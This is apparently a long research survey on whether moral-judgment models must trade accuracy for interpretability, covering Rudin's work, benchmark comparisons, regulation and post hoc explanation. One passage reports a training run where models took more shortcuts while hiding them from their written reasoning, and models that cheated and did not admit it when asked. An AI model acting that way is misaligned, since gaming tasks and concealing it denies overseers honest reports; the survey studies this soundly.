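In the kidney scenario, the jurors who voted for the opaque system thought its accuracy would mean fewer failed transplants. A choice model trained on the public's moral judgments might instead favor a parent over a heavy drinker when the transplant would work equally well for both. The 33 votes for system C don't show that jurors would accept such a ranking without an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues' slider has the same limitation. They reminded participants that accuracy depended on "correctly determining" which standby passengers needed to board urgently, so the study had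 already settled the moral question of who should get a seat.

The jurors' views on recruitment may be a better guide. If accuracy matters less when there is no single best candidate, it should also matter less when reasonable people disagree about what is right, and people should then put more weight on explanations. But participants in the trolley experiment followed moral advice just as readily when it came with no reasons, which suggests otherwise.

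No experiment appears to have tested which people prefer by varying a moral model's accuracy and interpretability separately. Researchers could do this with the kidney models by telling some participants that a model matches 77% of the public's choices and others that it matches 67%, then showing the model's weights to half of each group. If some of the model's verdicts depended on a factor that participants had already said shouldn't count, researchers could also test whether seeing the weights helped people reject those verdicts. That would show whether interpretability helps people judge when to rely on a model or only makes them rely on it more. A language model's written argument would be a poor substitute for the weights, because it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

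## How do researchers and regulators of trustworthy AI handle the trade-off?

In the citizens' juries and the slider studies, people had to choose between accuracy and explanation. Some researchers argue that this choice is seldom necessary, while others accept it and try to measure the loss or to say whose values should settle it. European law requires explanations of some automated decisions but doesn't require interpretable models. Most of this work concerns problems such as loan defaults, where predictions can later be checked against outcomes, so each response needs separate testing before anyone applies it to moral judgment.

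### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data whose features have a natural meaning, such as age or number of past crimes. On such data, she writes, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

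Rudin blames the myth partly on a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, printed in a 2016 funding announcement. The chart shows models becoming less explainable as they become more accurate, but it isn't based on data and its axes have no units. Rudin also asks which algorithms would produce such a curve, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would hardly be fair.

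She also objects that the chart seems to show several algorithms running once on a fixed dataset, whereas data scientists usually look at their results, repair the data and try again. Rudin did this on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing algorithms did. The most accurate models at the end were short and readable.

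Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm produced an alternative model with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The shorter model is also less prone to clerical errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

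COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, however, because it is opaque only through secrecy. Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. A 2018 competition is more relevant. The credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature, much like the two-stage model of kidney choices. The entry won a prize, and Rudin reports that opaque models performed no better on the data.

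### The Rashomon set

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that someone is willing to tolerate. A finite dataset often can't single out one model, so many models with different predictions may fit it about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler one can approximate, and the simpler one may then belong to the set too. Rudin presents this as a theory that would explain why different algorithms so often perform alike. It makes an accurate simple model likely without guaranteeing that one exists or that anyone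 can find it.

Moral data seem to suit the argument because people often contradict their own earlier answers. If two models match 76% and 77% of 1,000 judgments, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The difference could easily be due to chance, so a researcher would lose little by choosing the simpler model.

But models with similar accuracy can give different verdicts. Two models that each match 76% of yes-or-no judgments could disagree on up to 48% of cases, if they never err on the same case. For a bank, two models that approve different customers but have the same default rate may be equally good, but in ethics someone has to answer for each verdict. The choice model and the neural network for driverless cars were only 1.1 points apart, but they disagreed about whether most people would save a pregnant woman or a cat. Rudin sees this variety as an opportunity,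 since experts can choose the model they find easiest to interpret. For moral models, they could also choose one whose weights they are prepared to defend.

### What the large comparisons found

The strongest evidence that interpretable models are less accurate comes from a study of 90 binary classification datasets. The researchers compared the best opaque model for each dataset with the best small decision tree, rule list or logistic regression. The opaque model did better on 62 datasets (68.89%), and the interpretable one did at least as well on the other 28. The difference was small on most datasets and very large on a few. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarizes the study but reverses this result, reporting that the interpretable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets.

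The size of that loss depends on a strict definition of interpretability. The researchers allowed an interpretable model at most seven rules, coefficients or end points, reasoning that people can't hold more than about seven items in mind. The best choice model for driverless cars has 22 weights, so it would not have qualified.

Comparisons with a looser definition find a smaller gap or none. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against five opaque ones on 20 datasets and found that the additive models were competitive. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers comparing additive models with neural networks on a total of 430 datasets and found neither kind consistently better. Networks tended to perform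 better when there were more data and more features, although their advantage had narrowed over time. This fits the driverless-car results, where the network did better only with a great deal of data.

An additive model may even have an advantage on unfamiliar cases. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model that also scores pairs of features. It ranked in the top third of more than 30 models across 300 datasets. They then removed a region from the middle of each of 40 datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed region. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading opaque method that combines many decision trees.

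This is encouraging for moral models, which will have to handle combinations of facts that no survey included. But the missing regions had training cases around them, so the test doesn't cover cases more extreme than any in the training data, such as a kidney patient with five dependents. The relationship between features and answers also stayed the same in the missing regions, whereas people's moral rules may change in unusual cases.

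Some of these "interpretable" models are hard to interpret. With ten features, a model that scores every feature and every pair has 10 curves and 45 surfaces to inspect. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a single smooth hump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and approached the accuracy of those that score pairs, so the irregular detail may be largely unnecessary.

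Finding a good interpretable model can also take work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For predicting categories, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a dataset were little help in choosing one. Methods that search for very short models also took much longer to train. Most moral verdicts are categories, so a researcher who finds one interpretable model inaccurate has learned little about the others, as the kidney studies showed.

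### Putting a price on interpretability

Rudin's own methods allow for a trade-off between accuracy and length. One looks for the list of rules that minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus $\lambda$ times the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so improves training accuracy by at least one percentage point.

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, develop this idea further. They observe that people take in a model one piece at a time, so they build it in the same way. In a weighted sum, a step changes one weight. In a decision tree, a step adds one split. They measure how hard a sequence of steps is to follow by

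$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k\, c(m_k)$$

where $c(m_k)$ is the error of the model after step $k$, $K$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ sets the importance of later steps relative to earlier ones. A low value of $L$ means that the model is easy to follow. When $\gamma$ is very large, the formula simply favors fewer steps. When it is very small, the formula favors sequences whose early models already make sense.

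One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight. The most accurate formula adds 2.12 times height and subtracts 0.94 times weight (both on a standardized scale). Introducing height first gives an error of 1.13 after one step and 0.25 after two. Introducing weight first gives an error of 4.74 after one step, worse than the 2.04 from using neither feature, because the model at that point predicts lower ages for heavier children. A third option chooses the best coefficient at each step without looking ahead. Its errors are 0.42 and 0.39, so it is more accurate than the height-first option after one step but less accurate after two.

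With $\gamma = 1$, $L$ is 0.42 + 0.39 = 0.81 for the step-by-step option and 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38 for the accurate formula. The step-by-step option is easier to follow but has 0.14 more error, so there is a trade-off. With $\gamma = 10$, $L$ is 43.2 for the step-by-step option and 36.3 for the accurate formula. The accurate formula is now also easier to follow, so the trade-off disappears. Whether there is a trade-off can therefore depend on what people count as interpretable.

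Bertsimas and colleagues map the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy by finding the most accurate model at each level of interpretability and plotting the results as a curve. They did this for models that predict average test scores in California schools, starting from one that used only the percentage of students with subsidized lunches. From the curve, they chose a model four steps from the starting model.

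| Step | Change to the model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Subsidized lunches only | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add average income in the district | 0.122 |
| 2 | Reduce the weight on subsidized lunches | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add the percentage of students learning English | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per student | 0.097 |

The lowest possible error was 0.095. Three steps achieve 85% of the available improvement and the fourth brings it to 93%, so shortening the model by leaving out the last step would lose 8% of the available improvement.

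The method would work on structured moral data. The choice models for driverless cars already give a rough curve of accuracy against the number of weights. Going from two weights to 20 added 10.2 points of accuracy, and two more weights, for moral principles, added another 3.1. But accuracy here measures agreement with the people who answered, so adding the victim's age might look worthwhile despite the German commission's rule. Modelers could exclude such steps in advance, but the curve doesn't show which ones to exclude or how much accuracy to give up.

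### Is it a choice between values?

Many philosophers think that only moral or social values can settle how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. A less accurate medical model may miss a disease, while doctors may not notice the mistakes of a less interpretable one, and deciding which risk is worse isn't a purely technical matter. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that doesn't represent the OECD's own views, similarly says that the choice depends on context. It suggests that when the consequences are substantial, slightly lower accuracy may be acceptable if the model becomes much easier to understand. The citizens' juries reached nearly the opposite conclusion about stroke and kidney care, so agreeing that the choice depends on context seems to leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

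Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue against the view that values must always decide between accuracy and interpretability. They note that nobody has proved that the two conflict, whereas there is a proof that two common measures of fairness do. In their account, a trade-off is real only if it is impossible to have both goods at once and the choice is hard, with each option better in some important respect.

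Sometimes a model can be both interpretable and accurate, as in Rudin's examples. In other cases the choice is easy. AlphaFold, an opaque system that predicts protein shapes, is useful because its predictions are accurate, and scientists can test them by experiment. Grote and Buchholz conclude that accuracy clearly matters more there, at least for now, and that researchers can reach this conclusion without consulting moral values. They also see a limit to Rudin's approach, since machine learning often helps most with images and other data that lack ready-made features.

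Grote and Buchholz also discuss the argument that there is no conflict because interpretability doesn't help. In some experiments, people who used a simple model followed its predictions more closely but made no better decisions, or became overconfident in output that was obviously wrong. They are cautious about these results because the participants were mostly students or online recruits with no experience of the models. The same caution applies to moral advice, because an ethics committee that uses a model every week might learn to spot errors that a first-time user would miss.

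Their argument depends on a well-specified purpose, which moral models often lack. A polling company that wants to forecast survey answers has one, and can choose the most accurate model. If a hospital wants to rank kidney patients, it first has to decide whether the model should match the judgments of the public, the doctors or an ethics committee. That is a moral decision, and it determines what "accurate" means. The hospital may then be able to choose between a choice model and a neural network for technical reasons alone, but only because it has already made the value judgment.

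Organizations weigh more than accuracy and interpretability. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, most of whom worked with European institutions, and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with regulations, cost and speed. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system, and some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability, "you would just not get the approval". Two others said that European banking authorities don't allow opaque models in decision-making, though this is their account of the rules.

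Ease of understanding mattered mainly for getting colleagues to use a model. One data scientist said, "If I cannot communicate what I'm doing, no one will consume it," and had to translate technical charts into simple descriptions because the business team was used to reading regression coefficients.

Treating compliance as a condition suits moral models. A kidney program could first reject any model that relies on a forbidden factor, however accurate it is, and then compare only the models that remain. Interpretability would help at the first stage, because people need to know which factors a model uses before they can apply the rule. Accuracy is harder to treat as a condition, because nobody can count wrong moral verdicts the way a bank counts defaults.

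### Laws, guidance and a proposed ban

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Rudin objects that an explanation of an opaque model can satisfy the law's "right to an explanation", and that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. Billa and colleagues cite both data protection law and the EU's more recent AI Act as sources of strict transparency requirements for high-risk systems. In the United States, lenders must be able to explain why they refused someone credit, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

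Official guidance can recommend a type of model. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the public sector, advises teams to consider the context and potential impact first, and to use standard interpretable techniques when possible. It doesn't rule out opaque systems, which have a separate guideline. The amount of care should also match the stakes, so a spam filter needs less than a system that detects cancer. A program that chooses between patients would need close to the most care.

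Rudin proposes a stricter rule, under which nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker version that would require organizations introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether any gain in accuracy is worth it, and developers would have to at least try interpretable methods.

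On the evidence so far, the strict rule would ban neural networks for predicting one person's kidney choices, since logistic regression did as well or better. Whether it would ban them for the driverless-car dilemmas depends on whether a regulator counts a 1.1-point difference as equal performance. It would probably allow Delphi, because no interpretable model has matched it on short descriptions of everyday conduct. The ban would therefore be weakest for dilemmas in ordinary language, where people have the most trouble anticipating a model's mistakes. The reporting rule would be more useful for those dilemmas, because researchers have rarely trained both kinds of model on the same stories.

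### Meaningful features and checkable outcomes

Rudin's denial of the trade-off depends on the data having meaningful features, and her account of how interpretability can improve accuracy also depends on people being able to check the outcomes. Moral data often meet only one of these conditions.

| Data and purpose | Do the features have a clear meaning? | Can people check the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
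| Kidney or driverless-car choices, to predict opinion | Yes | Yes, against new answers |
| The same choices, to decide who should be saved | Yes | No |
| Hospital cases that staff have rated, to advise on treatment | Yes, if the ratings are sound | Only against experts' opinions |
| Stories in ordinary language, to predict opinion | Not until someone extracts them | Yes, against new answers |

Only the first row fully meets both conditions, and it is also where interpretable models have lost little or no accuracy. Stories could come closer to meeting both conditions if people or language models extracted the right features from them.

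The second row presents a different problem, because correcting a moral model can make its predictions worse. When Rudin's team corrected a mistake in the New York data, their predictions improved, because the grid's failures were facts that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. But if a hospital finds that its choice model has learned a prejudice from the public and removes that prejudice, the model will match fewer of the public's answers.

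## Can an opaque model be explained after it has been trained?

So far, nobody has explained an opaque moral model well enough for the explanation to replace an interpretable model. Post hoc explanation is attractive for dilemmas described in ordinary language because it would let developers keep the accuracy of a model like Delphi. They could ask a language model to give reasons for its verdict, or study the numbers it computes while producing one. Both methods provide some information, but neither has reliably shown what produced a moral verdict.

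### Lofty reasons

Language models justify their moral choices in impressive terms. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. In one dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. The others involve a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, stolen food, a broken promise and a doctor who must decide whether to tell the truth. Each model answered in three ways: directly, after reasoning step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher.

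Other language models then sorted the answers into the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg.

| Kohlberg's stages | Typical concern | Models' answers | Human adults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Punishment and self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3–4 | Social expectations and rules | 13% | 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles, such as universal rights | 86% | 20% |

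Kasat and colleagues suspect that training taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. To test this, they compared the stage of each argument with the stage that best fitted the chosen action. The two were strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so most models' reasons broadly matched their choices. But some models consistently gave Stage 5 or 6 arguments for actions that seemed to fit Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained specifically for reasoning. The 0.61 figure doesn't measure how often mismatches occurred.

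Even a clear mismatch might not be incoherent, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and people at any stage can reach either choice. Someone might refuse to steal the drug because stealing is illegal, which is a Stage 4 reason, or because respect for property protects everyone's rights, which is closer to Stage 5. The sorting may also be biased. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the judges were trained similarly to the models they judged and might favor the same kind of language, and that people still need to check the classifications.

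A bigger problem is that a model's stated reasons can match its choices without being faithful to how it made them. Suppose a model ranks kidney patients by age, but its explanations always cite years of life gained. Younger patients usually gain more years, so the stated reason would fit nearly all of the model's choices. It would conflict with a choice only when an older patient stood to gain more years than a younger one.

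### Do stated reasons predict what a model will do?

Cases like that of the older patient suggest a better test. If a model's explanation is faithful, reading it should help people predict the model's answers to related cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this test using other language models as the predictors. The explanations improved predictions, but the size of the improvement varied greatly between datasets, from a score of 42.8% on diabetes data to 6.0% on Moral Machine dilemmas, the lowest of all.

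About 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from two very small models, led every predictor to the wrong answer. One misleading explanation came from GPT-5.2, in a dilemma where the car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model in production, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the number of unmentioned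 shortcuts may have roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Developers of moral models could easily create the same pressure as in Google's run, which did not concern moral verdicts. If they penalize a model for writing that an old patient's life matters less, the model might learn to leave out that reason and still rank the patient lower. Some models also have considerable control over what they write. Cheng (2026), quoting the figures from Google's report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this ability.

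Asking the model afterwards may not help either. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model they tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and they didn't reliably report it when asked.

Still, changing a model's written reasoning can change its answer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 100 moral scenarios. The models gave the expected answer 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any ethical theory, but 53.4% of the time when they had to use a single theory throughout, such as utilitarianism. However, the stated reasons may not be the only influence on a verdict. A verdict might depend both on the consequences the model describes and on the narrator's point of view, which its written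 reasoning leaves out.

### Inside a small moral network

Researchers can study a model's internal numbers instead of relying on the model's own explanation. Goel and colleagues did this with their transformer, which was 77.1% accurate on driverless-car dilemmas. They write that their design shows transparency and predictive power in moral choices "are not mutually exclusive".

The network has two layers and about 104,000 parameters, which is tiny for a transformer but over 30 times as many as the neural network that Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths compared with choice models. Each piece of input combines a type of character, the number of them and the side they are on. A three-layer version reached 77.5% accuracy, 0.4 points higher, but Goel and colleagues chose the two-layer network because it was easier to study.

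They first estimated how much each type of character influences the verdict. They generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and recorded $p$, the probability that the network favors a given group. The influence of character $c$ is

$$E[p \mid c \text{ in the group}, n_0, n_1] - E[p \mid c \text{ not in the group}, n_0, n_1]$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups.

| Character | Average change in the probability of favoring the group |
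|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +12 points |
| Baby in a stroller | +11 |
| Girl | +9 |
| Boy | +8 |
| Homeless person | −4 |
| Cat | −5 |
| Old woman | −6 |
| Criminal | −10 |

Because the calculation holds group sizes constant, the −10 means that a group's chances of being saved tend to be lower with a criminal in it than with someone else in the criminal's place. It doesn't mean that the network would choose to save nobody over a criminal. The table is still disturbing, because a criminal lowers a group's chances more than a cat does.

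These estimates are good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose the inputs and observed the outputs. But they could have done the same with any opaque model without looking inside it. The estimates are also averages, so they don't show how the network responds to unusual combinations, such as the pregnant woman and the cat that the choice model got wrong.

Goel and colleagues also tried to explain individual verdicts. For a choice between three men and three criminals, they calculated a relevance score for each of the network's 46 inputs, with the scores adding up to 1. The criminals scored 0.27 and the men 0.01 on each side. Male and female doctors scored 0.03 each, although the dilemma included none. The network receives an input for every type of character, even when the count is zero, so it may really be responding to their absence. But it is hard to see how a person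 could use this to check or dispute the verdict.

### The 45 neurons

The most ambitious part of their work is a search for a circuit, a small group of neurons responsible for the network's verdict. They first extracted a moral weight for each character type from the trained network by comparing characters in pairs, with a man's weight set to 1. They then added up the weights on each side of real dilemmas and labeled each dilemma with the side that had the higher total. The labels therefore come from a simple weighted sum rather than from the public's choices, and they don't always match the network's verdicts.

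Next, they looked for neurons in the second layer whose activity distinguished dilemmas with one label from those with the other, and found 45 out of 256. A simple classifier using only these neurons could recover the label about 95% of the time.

Finally, they switched off the 45 neurons. The network's agreement with the labels in 350,000 test dilemmas fell from 92.1% to 90.8%. Switching off 45 random neurons had almost no effect, so the circuit does contribute something. But always giving the more common label would have matched 77.7%, and the network kept about 92% of its 14.4-point margin over this baseline without the circuit.

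The network may compute the same information in several places, so that other neurons can compensate when these 45 are missing. Or the 45 neurons may mostly reflect a decision made elsewhere. Either way, they contain almost enough information to reconstruct the labels, but the network's verdicts barely depend on them, so treating them as the explanation of those verdicts would be badly misleading.

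The 92.1% is perhaps more useful, because it means that a weighted sum, which people can read, reproduces most of the network's verdicts. The sum achieves about 65% of the possible improvement over the 77.7% baseline (14.4 / 22.3). However, it fails to reproduce 79 verdicts in every 1,000, and these may include the exceptions that are the main reason to prefer a network over a choice model.

These results show that a fairly small network can predict well and that researchers can learn something about how it works. But they don't show that transparency and accuracy are compatible, because the network still isn't transparent: nobody can yet follow a dilemma through it from input to verdict. Goel and colleagues also found that attention to criminal status was concentrated in one part of the first layer, and they suggest that developers could reduce the bias against criminals by altering that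 part. Doing this would be a valuable test of their explanation, but they didn't try it, and they located the bias with a measure based on correlations.

The choice models provide better evidence for their conclusion. The best of them was just as accurate on its own subset of the decisions, and it needs no post hoc explanation.

### Moral concepts in large language models

Large language models have billions of parameters, so researchers usually look for particular concepts in them rather than trace the whole computation. If they can predict from a model's internal numbers whether its input is about unfairness, the concept of unfairness is *decodable*. This doesn't show that the model uses the concept to reach its verdict, as the 45 neurons illustrate.

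Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five moral concepts in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, essentially the same five areas that MoralStrength covers. For each one, they gave the models about 200 short scenarios and recorded the internal numbers after the last word. They then subtracted the average for other scenarios:

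$$v_{\text{care}} = \text{average}(\text{care scenarios}) - \text{average}(\text{other scenarios})$$

The result is a direction in the space of internal numbers. If it represents care, other texts about care should score higher along it. Yu and colleagues tested this with Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. In the seven models trained only to predict text, and not to follow instructions, the posts scored higher along the matching direction in all 35 combinations of model and concept. The separation was sometimes slight, though. Yu and colleagues report an AUC, a measure of separation, above 0.55 in every case, where chance would give 0.5, and they used the layer that separated the posts best.

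They then tested whether the directions affect what the models do. While a model was answering, they changed its internal numbers from $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. A positive push along the care direction should make the model give higher ratings to questionnaire statements about care, and a negative push should lower them. This worked in 68 of 70 combinations, with the ratings changing roughly in proportion to the push. In four models, they also broke the directions down into narrower features. Some of the care features in one Llama model responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, which is closer to the kind of reason that a person would give.

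This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone, but it doesn't fully explain a moral verdict. The experiment measured answers to questionnaires about values and political views, so it doesn't show how the model would choose between two kidney patients. It also shows the direction's effect when researchers manipulate it, which may differ from its normal effect. To show that a model relies on the care direction, researchers would need to remove that direction while the model judges a dilemma and see whether the verdict changes.

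An explanation may also stop being accurate when developers update the model. After developers trained the models to follow instructions, the same relative push had more than three times its earlier effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but only a quarter to a half of its earlier effect in the Qwen models.

### Shifts between ethical theories

Huang, Kwak and An studied the reasoning itself by having GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step drew on each. The theory with the most points changed in 55–58% of moves between consecutive steps, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16–18% of answers. These figures may exaggerate how much the reasoning changed. The leading theory typically received only about 35 points, so a small difference in wording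 could put another one ahead.

Huang and colleagues could partly decode these scores from the internal numbers of the two open models, Llama and Qwen. Their predictions had 17–22% less error than predictions based only on the step number. Decoding worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and at layer 17 in Qwen. But Huang and colleagues took the internal numbers just after the model had written each step, so the predictions may partly reflect the text it had already written. If so, a person could learn most of the same information by reading that text.

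Steering the models toward consistency gave contradictory results. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory than when they switched. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but changed it from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. Compression may explain some of the change, because the researchers compared steered, compressed models with unsteered, uncompressed ones.

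They also estimated that the layers most responsive to steering would be layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where decoding worked best. They calculated this from stored internal values without passing the changes through the rest of the model, and they base no causal claim on it. For now, their work shows that researchers can detect which theory a model's reasoning resembles, but not that the theory determined the answer.

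### What an explanation would have to show

A post hoc explanation can replace readable weights only if people can use it for the same purposes. One purpose is to foresee mistakes, so the explanation must predict the model's verdicts on new cases. Tests of the explanation should include unusual cases, because a simple summary can match a model on ordinary ones and miss the exceptions.

The factors in the explanation must also be the ones that determine the model's verdicts. Suppose a hospital says that its model ranks kidney patients by dependents and years of life gained. Changing either factor should change the ranking as the explanation implies, and changing anything else should have no effect. The hospital could test this by changing only a patient's age. If the ranking changes, the explanation is incomplete, even if it sounds reasonable. If the explanation refers to a concept or circuit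 inside the model, removing it should remove most of the effect that the explanation says it has on the model's actual moral verdicts. Developers would have to repeat these tests whenever they retrain the model.

Readable weights show that nothing else matters, which is much harder to show for an opaque model. Rudin goes further and argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of an opaque model would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. If the explanation were also readable, the hospital could use it to rank the patients.

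Her argument applies to explanations of a whole model, but people sometimes need only an explanation of one decision. A patient who loses a place may only want to know whether the hospital would have ranked her higher if it had recorded her second dependent. The hospital can find out by correcting the record and running the model again, even if the model is opaque. Rerunning one patient's case can't assure a regulator that age never affects the ranking, so the regulator would still have good reason to require an interpretable model.

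## Can an opaque model be used to improve an interpretable one?

An opaque model can improve an interpretable one by showing which of its mistakes are avoidable. For this purpose the opaque model only has to predict well, and nobody needs to explain how it works. Agrawal and colleagues call the method *scientific regret minimization*, because it concentrates on errors that a better model would not have made. They developed it on the driverless-car dilemmas, where the choice model was about one percentage point less accurate than the neural network. It has four steps:

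1. Train a neural network on a large set of judgments.
2. Fit a choice model to the same judgments.
3. List the dilemmas on which the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Find something that these dilemmas have in common, add it to the choice model as a new term, and refit the model.

The researchers repeat the last two steps until the choice model predicts about as well as the network.

### Why not compare the choice model with people's answers?

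It may seem odd to correct a model of human judgment against another model when the human judgments are available. The reason is that the judgments contain noise. For each dilemma $x$, let $f(x)$ be the true share of people who would save the left side, $y$ the share in the data, $g(x)$ the choice model's prediction and $\hat f(x)$ the network's. The share in the data is the true share plus a chance error with variance $\sigma^2$, so the average squared gap between the data and the choice model is

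$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

The first term on the right is the choice model's real error, which researchers want to find. The second is noise, which no model can predict. If they use the network's predictions instead of the data, the noise disappears, but the network's own error, $\hat f - f$, takes its place:

$$E[(\hat f-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + E[2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2]$$

The network is therefore the better guide when

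$$E[2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2] < \sigma^2$$

A network's errors usually shrink as it learns from more dilemmas, while the noise in each dilemma stays the same, so the inequality should hold once there is enough data.

Suppose that 80% of people would save the left side and the choice model predicts 70%, an error of 10 points. If only 25 people answer, the share in the data will typically be off by 8 points. Suppose also that the network is typically off by 3 points and that its errors are unrelated to the choice model's. The choice model's true squared error is 100, but researchers would measure an average of 100 + 64 = 164 against the data and 100 + 9 = 109 against the network.

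Noise is a bigger problem when researchers look only at the largest gaps. Among 100 dilemmas like this one, the largest chance error would be about 20 points. Among 10,000, it would be more than 30 points, three times the choice model's real error, so the largest gaps would be flukes.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that the network is useful. If both models make the same mistake, the gap between them understates the real error. A network that copied the choice model exactly would satisfy the inequality but reveal nothing. Researchers can't check the inequality on real data, because they don't know $f$. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that it holds once the network predicts new answers better than the choice model. By that rule, the method could not have helped with the kidney choices, where no network beat logistic regression on the real participants' answers.

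### Four people and four pets

The largest gap between the choice model and the data came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Someone who trusted the data would have tried to explain why almost everyone chose to save the animals.

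Agrawal and colleagues looked at 44 similar dilemmas, in which the car was heading for the same kinds of people and an equal number of pets stood in the other lane. Only 11.3% to 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% is almost certainly wrong. Chance can't explain it, since the share among 649 people would typically differ from a true 17% by only 1.5 points. A fault in the data seems more likely, such as one visitor answering the same dilemma hundreds of times.

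The network avoided the error because it had learned from similar dilemmas. But for the same reason it could miss a dilemma that is a real exception, so checking the similar dilemmas by hand is a useful precaution.

### Repairing the choice model

Most of the largest gaps between the choice model and the network occurred when a person was crossing illegally in front of the car while an animal crossed legally on the other side, like the pregnant woman and the cat in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*.

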